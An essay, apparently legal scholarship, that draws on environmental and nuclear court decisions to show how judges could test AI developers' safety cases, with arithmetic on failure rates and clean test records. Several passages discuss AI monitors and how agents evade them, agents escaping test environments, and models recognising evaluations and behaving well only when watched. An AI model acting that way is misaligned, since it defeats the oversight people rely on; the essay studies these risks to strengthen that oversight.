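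The Ninth Circuit's *South Fork Band v. DOI* (2009) concerned a gold mine expansion at Mount Tenabo in Nevada. The company would pump out groundwater to keep the mine dry, and the Bureau of Land Management identified fifty springs and a creek as the most likely to dry up. At least fifteen springs would probably not recover within a century. The Bureau wrote only that the success of mitigation "would depend on site-specific conditions and details of the mitigation plan", a statement that applies to almost any safeguard.

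The Ninth Circuit called an assessment of effectiveness "an essential component" of the discussion and ordered an injunction until the Bureau completed an adequate study. The Bureau had argued that it could not predict exactly which springs would fail and should deal with problems as they arose. The judges replied that the Bureau could answer tentatively but had to give some sense of whether the springs could be saved. They also rejected the argument that the Bureau could skip studying pollution from an off-site ore plant because the plant held a state air permit. By the same reasoning, a security certificate would not show that an AI safeguard stops the particular harm at issue.

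In *Okanogan Highlands Alliance v. Williams* (Graber, 2000), the court upheld a study of another gold mine, this one in Washington State. The mine would leave a pit that would fill with water to form a 40-acre lake. The Forest Service modelled the lake's chemistry and predicted that the water would exceed state limits for several metals, including mercury and lead. It then rated each mitigation measure. "High" meant that the measure worked more than 90% of the time, "Moderate" generally meant 75 to 90%, and "Low" meant less than 75% or unknown.

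The study also set out nine steps to follow if the water quality still fell short, from emergency management to building a treatment plant and, if necessary, running it permanently. The company had to pay a security deposit calculated on the assumption that treatment would be needed. The steps were fairly general, but the court accepted that nobody could specify the exact treatment for a lake that did not yet exist.

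Both mines involved uncertainty about water, so uncertainty alone does not explain the different results. The Forest Service estimated the problem from what it knew and planned for the possibility that its estimate was wrong, whereas the Nevada study included no assessment of whether its measures could work. An AI developer also cannot foresee every trick that users will try, but it can report how its safeguard performed against known tricks and what staff will do about a new one.

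Graber conceded that the line between an adequate discussion and a mere list "is not well defined", and *Okanogan Highlands* may be too generous. The opinion does not explain how the agency reached its ratings. One "High" rating covered eight possible water treatments, with the choice among them left for later. A measure could be rated "Moderate" if no documentation existed but "logic" suggested that it worked. A developer could fill a safety case with ratings like these without testing anything, so a judge should ask for the test results that support them.

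### When mitigation is the reason for approval

Agencies often use mitigation to avoid writing a full environmental impact statement. They find that a project's effects would be significant, add measures to reduce them, and then issue a finding of no significant impact. A weak discussion of mitigation is a more serious flaw here, because the agency's only reason for skipping the full statement is that the measures will work.

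In *O'Reilly v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (Dennis, 2007), the Corps had allowed a builder to fill wetlands in Louisiana. *The End of the Subdivision Civilization as We Know It*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, describes a plan for houses on 80 acres, half of them wetland. In return, the builder acquired 47.5 acres in a mitigation bank, which is land set aside to offset losses elsewhere, and agreed to leave a planted buffer. The Corps found no significant impact. The Fifth Circuit held that finding arbitrary because the assessment never explained how the measures would make the damage insignificant, according to ELR's digest, *O'Reilly v. Corps of Eng'rs* (2007).

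The builder had made definite commitments, down to the half acre. The main problem was that the Corps had not connected them to its conclusion. A developer could similarly describe a safeguard exactly, including the number of staff and the budget, without explaining why it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The Corps later tried to avoid this scrutiny in *Atchafalaya Basinkeeper v. U.S. Army Corps of Eng'rs*, a 2018 Fifth Circuit pipeline case. It argued that *O'Reilly* applied only when an agency first found the effects significant and then relied on mitigation to reduce them, whereas here it had considered the project and the mitigation together. The court adopted different levels of scrutiny for the two kinds of finding, over one judge's objection.

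That distinction would work poorly for AI. A developer that tests its model only with the safeguards on never has to say how dangerous the model would be without them. A court should therefore ask for test results with and without the safeguards. If the model is nearly harmless without them, a brief account of the safeguards may be enough. If it could help someone attack a power grid, the safety case depends on the safeguards and should contain strong evidence that they work.

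### An agency "on duty"

The fullest judicial treatment of safeguards comes from three disputes over nuclear power. The United States has no permanent place to put spent reactor fuel, which stays dangerous for thousands of years, so most of it sits in deep pools of water at the power plants. In 2010 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that plants could safely store the fuel for at least sixty years after their licences ended, twice as long as it had previously said, and found that the extra time would have no significant environmental impact. The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), in an opinion by Chief Judge Sentelle.

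Some pools had already leaked and contaminated groundwater. The NRC answered that those leaks had done negligible near-term harm to health. Sentelle replied that this was little evidence about leaks over decades of further storage, since the earlier ones might have been harmless because of site conditions or "even sheer luck". The NRC also pointed to improvements that a task force had recommended, but plants had not yet tested them. Finally, the NRC relied on its own monitoring and enforcement. The court thought this amounted to saying that leaks would not happen because the NRC was "on duty". The judges gave the agency full credit for its inspections but held that having a compliance programme could not support a scientific finding about future leaks.

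The NRC had studied fires in the pools more carefully and concluded that they were very unlikely, but it had not examined the consequences of a fire. The court cancelled the storage rule, holding that an agency has to consider both the probability of a harm and its consequences, unless the probability is effectively zero.

An AI developer could easily make the same arguments as the NRC. It could say that its earlier models caused no catastrophe, that better safeguards are on the way, and that a dedicated team watches the model around the clock. Even if all of that were true, a reader would not know how often the team misses something.

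### The fuller study

The NRC then wrote an environmental impact statement covering spent fuel at every plant. Several states and environmental groups sued again and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). Sentelle also wrote this opinion.

This time the NRC had analysed large, sudden leaks and the history of smaller ones. It still cited its rules requiring plants to monitor their sites, but only as a reason staff would be more likely to notice a large leak. The D.C. Circuit accepted monitoring in that role. The court also repeated an earlier statement that NEPA does not require agencies to discuss "any particular mitigation plans", which is looser than the Ninth Circuit's requirement that agencies assess whether mitigation would be effective. An advocate who relies on *South Fork Band* should expect the other side to cite this decision.

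The court tolerated some large assumptions, including that people would keep guarding and maintaining the fuel forever. The NRC admitted that the results would be "catastrophic" if they stopped, but called this a remote possibility, partly because the government was unlikely to abandon such visible sites. A private company could not use that reasoning for its own monitoring team, because it can go bankrupt, change its priorities or move the team to another product, and outsiders might not notice for months.

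### Old reactors and a large margin

On July 21, 2026, the D.C. Circuit decided a third case, about extending the licences of ageing reactors. The NRC had concluded, for all plants together, that the environmental impact of severe accidents during the extra years would be "small", because accidents that damage a reactor's core are so unlikely. Two environmental groups objected that the agency had not properly considered how worn components and climate change might make such accidents more likely. Judge Garcia (2026) rejected the challenge in *Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

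The NRC had again relied heavily on its own oversight. Its rules forbid a renewal without "reasonable assurance" that the plant will manage the effects of ageing, and they require continued monitoring of active systems afterwards. It therefore assumed that components would fail at a constant rate rather than a rising one. The groups argued that this was the same "on duty" reasoning as in 2012.

Garcia disagreed, because the NRC had studied the accidents themselves, including their likelihood and consequences, in an appendix of more than 100 pages. The NRC used the oversight programmes to justify one assumption within that study, whereas in 2012 it had offered them in place of a study. Garcia also noted that the agency had done years of research on ageing after its staff identified gaps in their knowledge in 2014. The challengers had given no concrete reason to think that the programmes would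 fail.

The decision came a year after *Seven County* and repeatedly cited its call for deference, but the court distinguished the 2012 ruling rather than discarding it. An agency can still use a safeguard programme to support its analysis, but not to replace it.

A developer would have more trouble than the NRC meeting even that standard. The law required the programmes in *Beyond Nuclear*, and a regulator separate from the plant owners enforced them. A company that relies on its own monitoring policy inspects itself. Its policy can support a safety case, but the company should have to show that staff follow it.

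### Comparing the margin with what was left out

The NRC also had numbers on its side. In 1996 it had calculated a deliberately high estimate of the risk from severe accidents and judged even that to be small. Its newer estimates, from plants that had since applied for renewal, were on average about 120 times lower. Other factors pushed the risk up, but only four- or fivefold. (The NRC called the difference a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent", which is impossible, since nothing can fall by more than 100%. A figure 120 times lower has fallen by about 99.2%.)

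The court used this margin to decide how much detail it could demand. Ageing and storms mattered only because they might make an accident more likely, and Garcia wrote that the risk estimate would have to rise more than a hundredfold before the conclusion came into question. A more cautious calculation, which divides 120 by 5 to allow for the other factors, still gives a margin of 24. Nobody had suggested that worn parts or worse storms would multiply the risk by nearly that much, so the NRC did not have to model either precisely.

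The comparison can be written as a simple test. Let M be the highest acceptable risk divided by the estimated risk, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the amounts by which each omitted factor might multiply the estimate. The conclusion survives if

f₁ × f₂ × … < M

Suppose a developer estimates the risk from a model at a third of its own limit, so that M is 3, but its testers worked only in English and only as individuals. If attacks in other languages would double the risk, and people pooling their methods would double it again, the risk would be four times the estimate and exceed the limit. With a margin of 120, the same omissions would leave the risk at a thirtieth of the limit.

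A judge can question an omission without settling the science by asking the developer how large its margin is and the plaintiff how much the missing factor could plausibly change the result. The plaintiff should have at least a rough figure, since the challengers in *Beyond Nuclear* lost partly because they had none.

The test is only as reliable as the estimate of the margin, though. The NRC based its estimate on plant-by-plant studies made over almost thirty years, while a developer may have little more than expert guesses about a model that is a few weeks old. An average can also hide a plant, or a type of misuse, with almost no margin. And unlike the storms that threaten a reactor, people who want to misuse a model will look for the weakest safeguard and tell others when they find it. A factor that seems minor in ordinary use could then account for most of the risk.

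### Questions for an AI safeguard

No court has applied these decisions to an AI safeguard. A judge could use them to frame questions without knowing how the safeguard works internally.

| Question | What the environmental and nuclear cases suggest | Answer that should worry a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which failure does it address? | Fences along other streams did nothing for the three creeks | It addresses a different failure from the one in the safety case |
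| Who tested it, and how? | The court gave no weight to untested improvements to fuel pools | The team that built it tried it on an older model |
| How often does it fail? | The Nevada study never said whether mitigation could save the springs | "It has proved effective" |
| What would defeat it? | The NRC had to address worn parts and worse storms | The company has not identified anything |
| Is the company bound to keep it? | NRC rules forbid renewal if a plant cannot manage ageing | A product manager can switch it off |
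| What happens if it fails? | The NRC should have examined what a pool fire would do | Failure is too unlikely to plan for |

A failure rate needs some care, even apart from the sampling error in any small set of tests. Suppose a filter blocks 91% of dangerous requests, enough for a "High" rating at the Washington mine. Someone who can try 20 times, with each attempt independent of the others, has a chance of getting through at least once of

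1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.85

or 85%. The filter might still be useful if the company bans people after two attempts. The safety case should therefore give the failure rate for a determined person over a realistic period, as well as for a single request.

Developers often say that they have several layers of safeguards. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If the same attacks defeat both layers, the figure is one in 100. The developer should therefore have tested the layers together, against people trying to beat the whole system.

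The NRC's assumption of a constant failure rate would be hard to justify for AI monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A developer that tested a monitor on one model should have to explain why the result holds for the next model. *Beyond Nuclear* allows a general study to cover many plants, but each renewal applicant must still disclose significant new information.

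Whether a safeguard is binding depends partly on where the company wrote it down. SB 53 makes a safeguard promised in a large developer's published framework binding until the company changes the framework. A safeguard described only in an internal safety case may be just a current practice. A mitigation plan under NEPA "need not be legally enforceable, funded or even in final form", as Graber wrote, quoting an earlier case. That standard is reasonable for a document that only has to inform a decision, but it would be strange to apply it to one that assures the public that a model is safe.

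OpenAI's containment breach in September 2026 shows why the last question in the table matters. The monitoring software detected the agent quickly, but the job ran for more than two hours afterward. A safety case that reported only how often the monitor raised an alarm would have left out how long the agent could keep acting after an alarm.

Developers can fairly object to answering all this in public, because a list of conditions that defeat a safeguard would also help attackers. The same concern applies to nuclear plants. A company can address it by redacting the published version or showing the details to a judge under a protective order, but it still needs to have the answers.

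### Two paragraphs about one monitor

The two invented examples below show the difference between a conclusory account of a safeguard and a supported one. Both describe a monitor that watches AI agents while they work inside a company.

> A dedicated safety team oversees the comprehensive, multi-layered programme that monitors our agents. Earlier models worked under it without serious incident, and we continue to strengthen it. We therefore assess the remaining risk as low.

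> The monitor's only purpose is to stop an agent from using company passwords on systems outside its task. An outside team staged 400 attempts with the model we plan to use, and the monitor missed 12 of them (3%). In nine of the 12, several agents had divided the work. We have therefore barred agents from sharing tasks until the team has repeated the test. If the monitor goes down, the agents' passwords stop working within a minute. Only the head of security can override this, and the system logs every override.

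The first paragraph repeats the NRC's mistakes in the 2012 case almost exactly by relying on a good record, future improvements and a team on duty. It could read the same even if the monitor missed half of all attempts. A court applying the 2012 decision could reject it without hearing from an AI expert.

The second paragraph could still be wrong. The outside team may have thought of only the obvious attacks, and a 3% miss rate might be far too high if the passwords give access to something important. The paragraph also omits how much harm an agent could do in the minute before its passwords stop working. But these are specific weaknesses that an opposing expert can investigate, and a court can make the company produce the logs, the 12 failures and the test plan.

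The ban on shared tasks is better evidence of a substantive safety case than the precise test numbers are. A company can run a test, report the result and ignore it, but this company found a weakness and gave up something useful because of it. A judge can check whether the ban took effect before the agents started work.

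## How the safety case treats uncertainty, worst cases and dissenting experts

Even after thorough testing, some dangers will never have materialised, others will have no agreed probability, and qualified people may think the developer has misjudged the rest. A developer can address these doubts in its safety case, or omit them to sound more confident. Agencies face the same choice in environmental reviews under NEPA, and judges have had to decide when an agency may omit a doubt.

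### When a disaster is too unlikely to study

Agencies don't have to analyse risks that are "remote and speculative". Without some such limit nobody could finish a study, but nuclear regulators used this one for years to avoid analysing the worst reactor accidents. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed sorting accidents into nine classes. Studies of individual plants could ignore class nine, in which several systems fail in succession and the core may melt. The D.C. Circuit accepted this exclusion in a 1975 decision, though it warned against equating risk with damage alone or probability alone (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

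Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and the next year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require studies of severe accidents. But it still refused to consider whether individual plants should make design changes that might limit the harm, such as adding vents that filter radioactive gas. A citizens' group challenged that refusal over the Limerick plant, 25 miles from Philadelphia.

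The NRC's lawyers told the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, that severe accidents were remote and speculative. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, Judge Becker (1989) rejected the argument because the NRC itself had never made that finding. Its staff had said only that the likelihood was "small and comparable to that of other reactors". Becker also doubted that the NRC could reasonably have made the finding, since it had spent $50 million studying such accidents and the plant's owner had spent tens of millions preparing for them. NRC staff then wrote a supplement that evaluated the design changes.

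Becker also refused to let the NRC settle the question for every plant at once, because the consequences of an accident depend on where the plant is. The NRC expected about seven million people to live within fifty miles of Limerick by 2000, so an accident there would do far more damage than the same accident in a remote area. By the same logic, a developer's finding that a model is safe for a few hundred testers would not show that it is safe for a hundred million customers.

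No court has said how small a probability must be to count as remote, and a figure for one plant can mislead. In 1983 the NRC set a goal that the chance of a large core melt should be below one in 10,000 per year of operation. Garcia counted 94 operating reactors at the end of 2024. If each one only just met the goal and they failed independently, the chance of at least one melt in 20 years would be

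1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁸⁸⁰ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. A developer that calls a risk remote should therefore say whether it means the risk from one conversation, from one customer, or from everyone who will use the model.

The challengers at Limerick lost on two other omissions. The NRC had left out sabotage because it had no way to estimate the probability. Becker upheld this, despite evidence of at least eleven acts of insider sabotage between 1971 and 1981, because the challengers had not proposed a workable method. The NRC had also stopped counting economic losses one year after an accident, on the ground that later losses would depend on the clean-up. Becker called a year "surprisingly short", given that the NRC had recognised that land might stay closed for over thirty years, but deferred anyway. This second ruling seems too generous to the NRC. If later losses could vary widely, the NRC could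 have reported a range. Leaving them out had the same effect on the total as assuming they were zero.

### Whether to count terrorists

Courts have disagreed about whether regulators must consider sabotage by outsiders. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store spent fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider a terrorist attack on the casks. It argued that an attack was too far removed from the licensing decision, that nobody could calculate its probability, that studying one would amount to a worst-case analysis, and that the details were too sensitive for a public process.

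In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), Judge Sidney Thomas rejected all four for the Ninth Circuit. An agency can describe likely methods of attack, a site's weak points and what might escape without quantifying the risk. The NRC had required plants to do this since 1977, when it began making them prepare for a defined hypothetical attack. The court could not reconcile the NRC's claim that attacks were speculative with the "top to bottom" security review the agency had begun after September 11, 2001. Secrecy might justify withholding the analysis from the public, but it did not excuse the NRC from doing it. The NRC then wrote a supplementary assessment, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011).

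In between, the Third Circuit had ruled the opposite way, creating the split that Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study the effects of an aircraft attack before it renewed the Oyster Creek plant's licence. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Roth (2009) held that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's action. Roth reasoned that an attack on the plant did not meet that test, because it would require a criminal to act and every agency responsible for stopping terrorists to fail, and because the NRC had no control over the airspace. Roth compared the case to an earlier one, which held that the makers of fertiliser used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing were not liable for the attack.

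The Supreme Court has not resolved the split. *Seven County* seems closer to the Third Circuit's approach, because it also limits an agency's responsibility for effects that other people would cause. But Roth's reasoning about control fits a developer poorly, because the developer decides who can use its model and which requests the model refuses. Roth also applied a principle from injury law that someone may be responsible for another person's crime if they created a temptation that "a recognizable percentage of humanity" would yield to. That principle might cover a model that makes fraud or hacking easy, since those crimes are common, but it fits mass murder with a pathogen less well.

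Roth's other reason for ruling against New Jersey could be more useful to a careful developer. The NRC had concluded that an attack would release no more radiation than the severe accidents it had already studied, and the state offered no evidence against this. So an agency that cannot estimate the probability of a danger can instead show that the consequences would be no worse than those it has already analysed. A developer could similarly argue that deliberate sabotage by a model could do no more damage than a fault, because in either case the model has access only to a single test database. The argument works only if the access limits would also hold against a model's attempts to bypass them.

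The two courts also disagreed about what precautions prove. Thomas treated the NRC's security work as a sign that it took the threat seriously. Roth replied that taking precautions does not create a duty to write an environmental study. That rule is sensible, because without it an agency that prepared for a danger would be worse off than one that ignored it. But a developer whose safety framework sets a threshold for a danger will struggle to convince a judge that the danger was too fanciful to discuss.

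### What replaced the worst case

The 1978 regulations required a worst-case analysis when an agency could not get important information. In an example Thomas quotes from 1981 official guidance, the agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery if nobody knew how many young fish a power plant's cooling system would draw in.

The White House council dropped the requirement for a worst-case analysis in 1986. Under the new rule, an agency had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the likely effects using generally accepted methods. It still had to cover unlikely catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture". In *Robertson*, the Ninth Circuit still demanded a worst-case analysis for the mule deer, but the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the 1986 change had ended the requirement.

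The council rescinded the 1986 rule along with its other regulations in 2025. Under the statute now, an agency deciding which level of study to write need not do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and delay are reasonable. A developer might cite that provision to defend relying on existing tests. The defense would be weaker if the missing test would take a week and the model might help someone make a weapon.

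The council had good reason to abandon worst-case analysis. Someone can always imagine a worse case, and describing only the most extreme outcome tells readers little about the plausible ones. But agencies can also avoid a reasonable request by calling it a demand for worst-case analysis. The challengers at Diablo Canyon had asked what would probably happen if an attack succeeded, and Thomas held that this was a request for a range of outcomes, not the worst one. An AI developer that is asked what its agents could do during an hour without monitoring would make the NRC's mistake if it dismissed the question as a demand for worst-case analysis.

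### One sentence about dispersal

An agency can also mention a serious danger and still not analyse it. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned the release of genetically engineered organisms into the open environment. Its environmental statement for the rules warned that escaped organisms might find a niche, multiply and keep spreading after the experiments stopped. In 1978 NIH let its director make exceptions, and in 1983 it approved what would have been the first such release. Two University of California scientists, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, planned to treat potatoes, tomatoes and beans with bacteria they had altered so as not to trigger frost.

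NIH's expert committee first voted 7 to 5 in favour of the proposal, with two abstentions, and the director postponed approval. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee approved the plan 19 to 0. Yet its minutes contained only one sentence on dispersal, in which an evaluator accepted that air or insects might carry some bacteria away, but said that the number of living cells would be very small and that natural processes would limit their survival. The evaluator had taken the sentence almost word for word from the scientists' application.

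The D.C. Circuit upheld an order stopping the experiment. Judge Wright (1985), in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, pointed out that NIH had said how many bacteria might escape but not what they might do. He rejected the director's finding of "no significant risk" because a conclusory statement cannot make up for a missing analysis. NIH also could not simply say that the effects were unknown, since the regulations treated high uncertainty as a reason to consider a full environmental impact statement. Wright disagreed with the university that the only problem was the lack of a document titled "Environmental Assessment", because the analysis itself was missing.

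Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but had some sympathy for the scientists, whose unanimous vote made sense to him because similar bacteria already lived in nature. He also complained that the challengers had said nothing when NIH invited comments, and he feared that lawsuits would cripple a promising science. The first approved field test of altered bacteria began in 1987, according to a report cited in *Deliberate Release* (1988), and no ecological disaster followed. The committee may well have been right about the bacteria, but its minutes did not explain why.

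*Heckler* is probably the closest environmental precedent for an AI release, because it concerned a new technology, a low-probability danger, and experts who all approved. A judge reading a safety case could check whether its account of the main danger came from the team that wanted to launch. The judge could also ask what would follow if the rare failure happened. An assurance that a model would give out "very few" dangerous instructions is not reassuring, because people can copy them, just as bacteria can multiply.

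### Four criticisms of a pipeline

The next problem is what to do when outside experts say the analysis is wrong. The Dakota Access Pipeline carries crude oil beneath Lake Oahe, a reservoir that the Army Corps of Engineers created by flooding Sioux land. In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2021), Judge Tatel explained for the D.C. Circuit that several tribes depend on the lake for drinking water. The Corps let the pipeline cross after writing only an environmental assessment.

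Under the regulations then in force, an agency deciding whether to write a full impact statement had to consider whether the effects were "highly controversial". Courts understood this to mean a substantial dispute about the size or nature of the effects, not just strong opposition. In its brief, the Army Corps of Engineers (2020) argued that it had analysed each of the tribes' criticisms and rationally concluded that no such controversy remained. The judges examined four of the criticisms.

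| What the tribes' experts said | Why the Corps's reply failed |
|---|---|
| The leak-detection system could miss a slow leak of up to 1% of the flow, which might be thousands of barrels a day | The Corps defended the system but did not resolve the doubts about slow leaks, or about a federal study in which such systems had missed most leaks |
| The pipeline's operator had a poor safety record | The Corps relied on accident data for the industry as a whole and did not build the operator's own record into its estimate |
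| Ice and cold would slow the response to a spill | The Corps accepted that winter would make the work harder but did not carry the delay through into its analysis |
| The "worst-case" spill estimate assumed that people and equipment would stop a leak quickly | The Corps said its other assumptions were cautious, but did not show that they made up for this one |

The Corps objected that the trial judge had wrongly applied a standard from a 2019 decision about power lines near historic Jamestown, Virginia. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, according to Justia's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2021). That standard requires an agency to answer serious criticisms successfully, not just try to. McDonald's *Army Corps Violated NEPA By Failing to Prepare an EIS* reports that the court ordered a full impact statement and upheld the cancellation of the Corps's permission,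 but reversed an order to shut the pipeline and empty it of oil.

If a court applied this standard literally to AI, no developer could meet it, because experts disagree about almost every important safety claim. Courts would need to balance it with the Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a case about a dam, which allows an agency to rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts when specialists disagree. *Standing Rock* also concerned only whether the Corps had to write a longer study, and the regulation about controversy no longer exists. After *Seven County*, an agency that gave similar replies might win.

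The four exchanges are still a good guide to what counts as an answer. In each, the Corps said something relevant but did not answer the critics' main point. An AI developer would do the same if an outside tester reported that a monitor misses slow data theft and the developer replied that the monitor is the best available. The operator's record matters too, so a company whose agents have escaped from test environments should not estimate the chance of another escape from the industry average.

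Developers don't have to answer everyone who comments on a safety case. Garcia wrote that an agency may leave minor comments unanswered but must give a reasoned response to those that raise significant problems or challenge a fundamental premise of its decision. The same rule would be workable for safety cases, which can attract thousands of comments online.

### Judging the assessors when nobody can judge the physics

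Sometimes a judge can't tell whether an answer succeeds, and lawsuits over particle colliders are the extreme example. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, because they feared it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. They relied partly on NEPA, because the United States had helped pay for the collider. The trial judge dismissed the case because the American share, less than 10% of the cost, did not make the collider a major federal action. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010 because a speculative fear did not give the plaintiffs standing.

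Neither court considered whether the collider was safe. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson discussed how a judge could do so. A judge cannot check the calculations, and most physicists who could check them have some interest in the experiment. Johnson proposed that judges examine things they already understand, including the assessors' incentives, the biases of their group, and how often their earlier reasoning had turned out to be wrong.

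Johnson could examine both who had made the CERN collider's safety case and how the argument kept changing. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked at CERN. In 1999 physicists assessing an American collider concluded that such machines could not make black holes. Theorists later suggested that the CERN machine might, so a 2003 report relied on the prediction that any black hole would evaporate at once, a process nobody had observed. The 2008 report added astronomical evidence that dense stars have survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions at least as energetic as the collider's.

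Arithmetic supports looking at the people as well as the argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), split the chance of disaster into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety argument implies a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If such a flaw would mean a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million, making the true risk about a thousand times the stated one. Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

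There are good objections to Johnson's proposal. A biased expert can be right, and critics have incentives too. Most people able to assess a frontier model have worked for a developer, hope to, or have publicly campaigned against one. Treating every revised argument as a sign of unreliability would also discourage experts from admitting mistakes. CERN's last argument was much better than its first, and the collider has now run for years without harm.

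The most serious objection is that the method could stop almost anything. If the feared loss is the whole planet, any doubt about the experts seems to outweigh any benefit. In another collider case, in 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that however large the feared harm, the complainant still had to show at least some conceivable way the experiment could cause it. That is a sensible first requirement, and it is easier to meet for AI than for black holes, since OpenAI's models have already broken out of a test and attacked another company.

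Johnson's approach is better for deciding how much explanation to demand than for deciding who is right. Its most useful part is the record of past errors, because a judge can count them. Suppose a developer ran 20 experiments and each time put the chance of an escape at 1% or less, but agents escaped in three of them. If the forecasts were right and the experiments independent, three or more escapes would happen only about once in 1,000 such series. A judge could conclude without knowing any computer science that the developer's next forecast deserves less trust.

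### What a clean test record proves

Developers often report that a model never failed a safety test. How much this proves depends first on the number of tests. Let p be the chance of failure on each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

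(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the true rate were any higher than 1%, 300 tests in a row would pass less than one time in 20.

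| Tests with no failures | Highest failure rate still consistent with the result | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Testing alone can therefore almost never support a claim about very rare events. To show that a model fails less than once in ten million attempts, a developer would need 30 million clean tests. The developer may have other evidence, for example that the model cannot access the system it would need to attack, but then the safety case depends on that evidence and not on the test results.

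The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If 10% of real requests are in languages that nobody tested, 3,000 clean tests provide no evidence about that tenth, where the model might fail every time. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If staff wrote 30 questions and reworded each one a hundred times, the 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 30 would. And if the developer found a failure, fixed it, and ran the same tests again, the clean second run shows mainly that the model can now pass those tests, so the count should restart with new ones.

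A model that can recognise a test creates a harder problem, because it may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining n(1 − r) tests are informative, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − r))

If a model recognises 99% of 3,000 tests, only the 30 it doesn't recognise count, and the failure rate in real use could be 10%. If it recognises every test, the clean record places no limit on that rate. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model, shown one of each, could pick out the test about 83% of the time. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but a developer relying on a clean record should report whether it checked for both.

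### What to look for in an AI safety case

A judge can start with the assumptions. The safety case should state each one and explain what would happen to the conclusion if that assumption were wrong. The whole argument may depend on an assumption that appears only in a footnote or a test script.

The developer should give its estimates as ranges and explain where the ends came from. If five experts put the yearly chance of a serious incident at anywhere from 0.01% to 3%, an average would hide that the highest estimate is 300 times the lowest. The developer should say whether it would still release the model if the highest estimate were right. If it would not, it needs a reason for discounting that expert.

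The authors should also name the evidence that would defeat their claim, preferably before running the tests. A judge can check a commitment such as "We will not release the model if it completes any of these five attacks" against the results. If the authors cannot think of any result that would have changed their conclusion, that is strong evidence that the safety case is performative.

Finally, the safety case should state the best criticism in terms that the critic would accept, then either answer it or change the plan. Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers write a "risk case", a structured argument that the system is dangerous, to be read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, pointing out that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Still, a written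 opposing argument would give a judge a record of what the doubters thought and why the others disagreed, which the minutes in *Heckler* lacked.

Lawyers can also turn doubt into boilerplate. A developer could open every safety case with a page admitting that AI is unpredictable, tests are imperfect and experts disagree. This would be true but would not help anyone decide about a particular model. An admission of uncertainty is useful only when the developer connects it to a particular claim and says what it did in response, such as widening an estimate, adding a safeguard or delaying the launch.

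## A worked review of one safety case, from findings to court order

A judge who finds fault with a safety case still has to decide whether the fault matters and what to order. This section works through those decisions in an example whose figures, dates and events are all fictional.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that does office work for other businesses, such as paying invoices and updating records. Copies of the agent together perform 2 million tasks a day. Separate software, the monitor, watches for dangerous actions and blocks them. In its published framework, the company tolerates at most ten unblocked serious harmful actions a day, such as emptying a customer's bank account by mistake. The company tells customers that its tests show the agent stays within this limit. California's Attorney General sues under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the assurance was misleading.

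Now suppose the company wrote its safety case in one of two ways.

| | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 412 pages, with diagrams linking claims to evidence | A 38-page memo with spelling mistakes |
| Date | Finished three days before a launch announced six weeks earlier | Finished three weeks before executives met to decide |
| Tests of the agent | 3,000, with no harmful action | 300,000, with no harmful action |
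| Test conditions | One agent at a time | Teams of agents, as customers use them |
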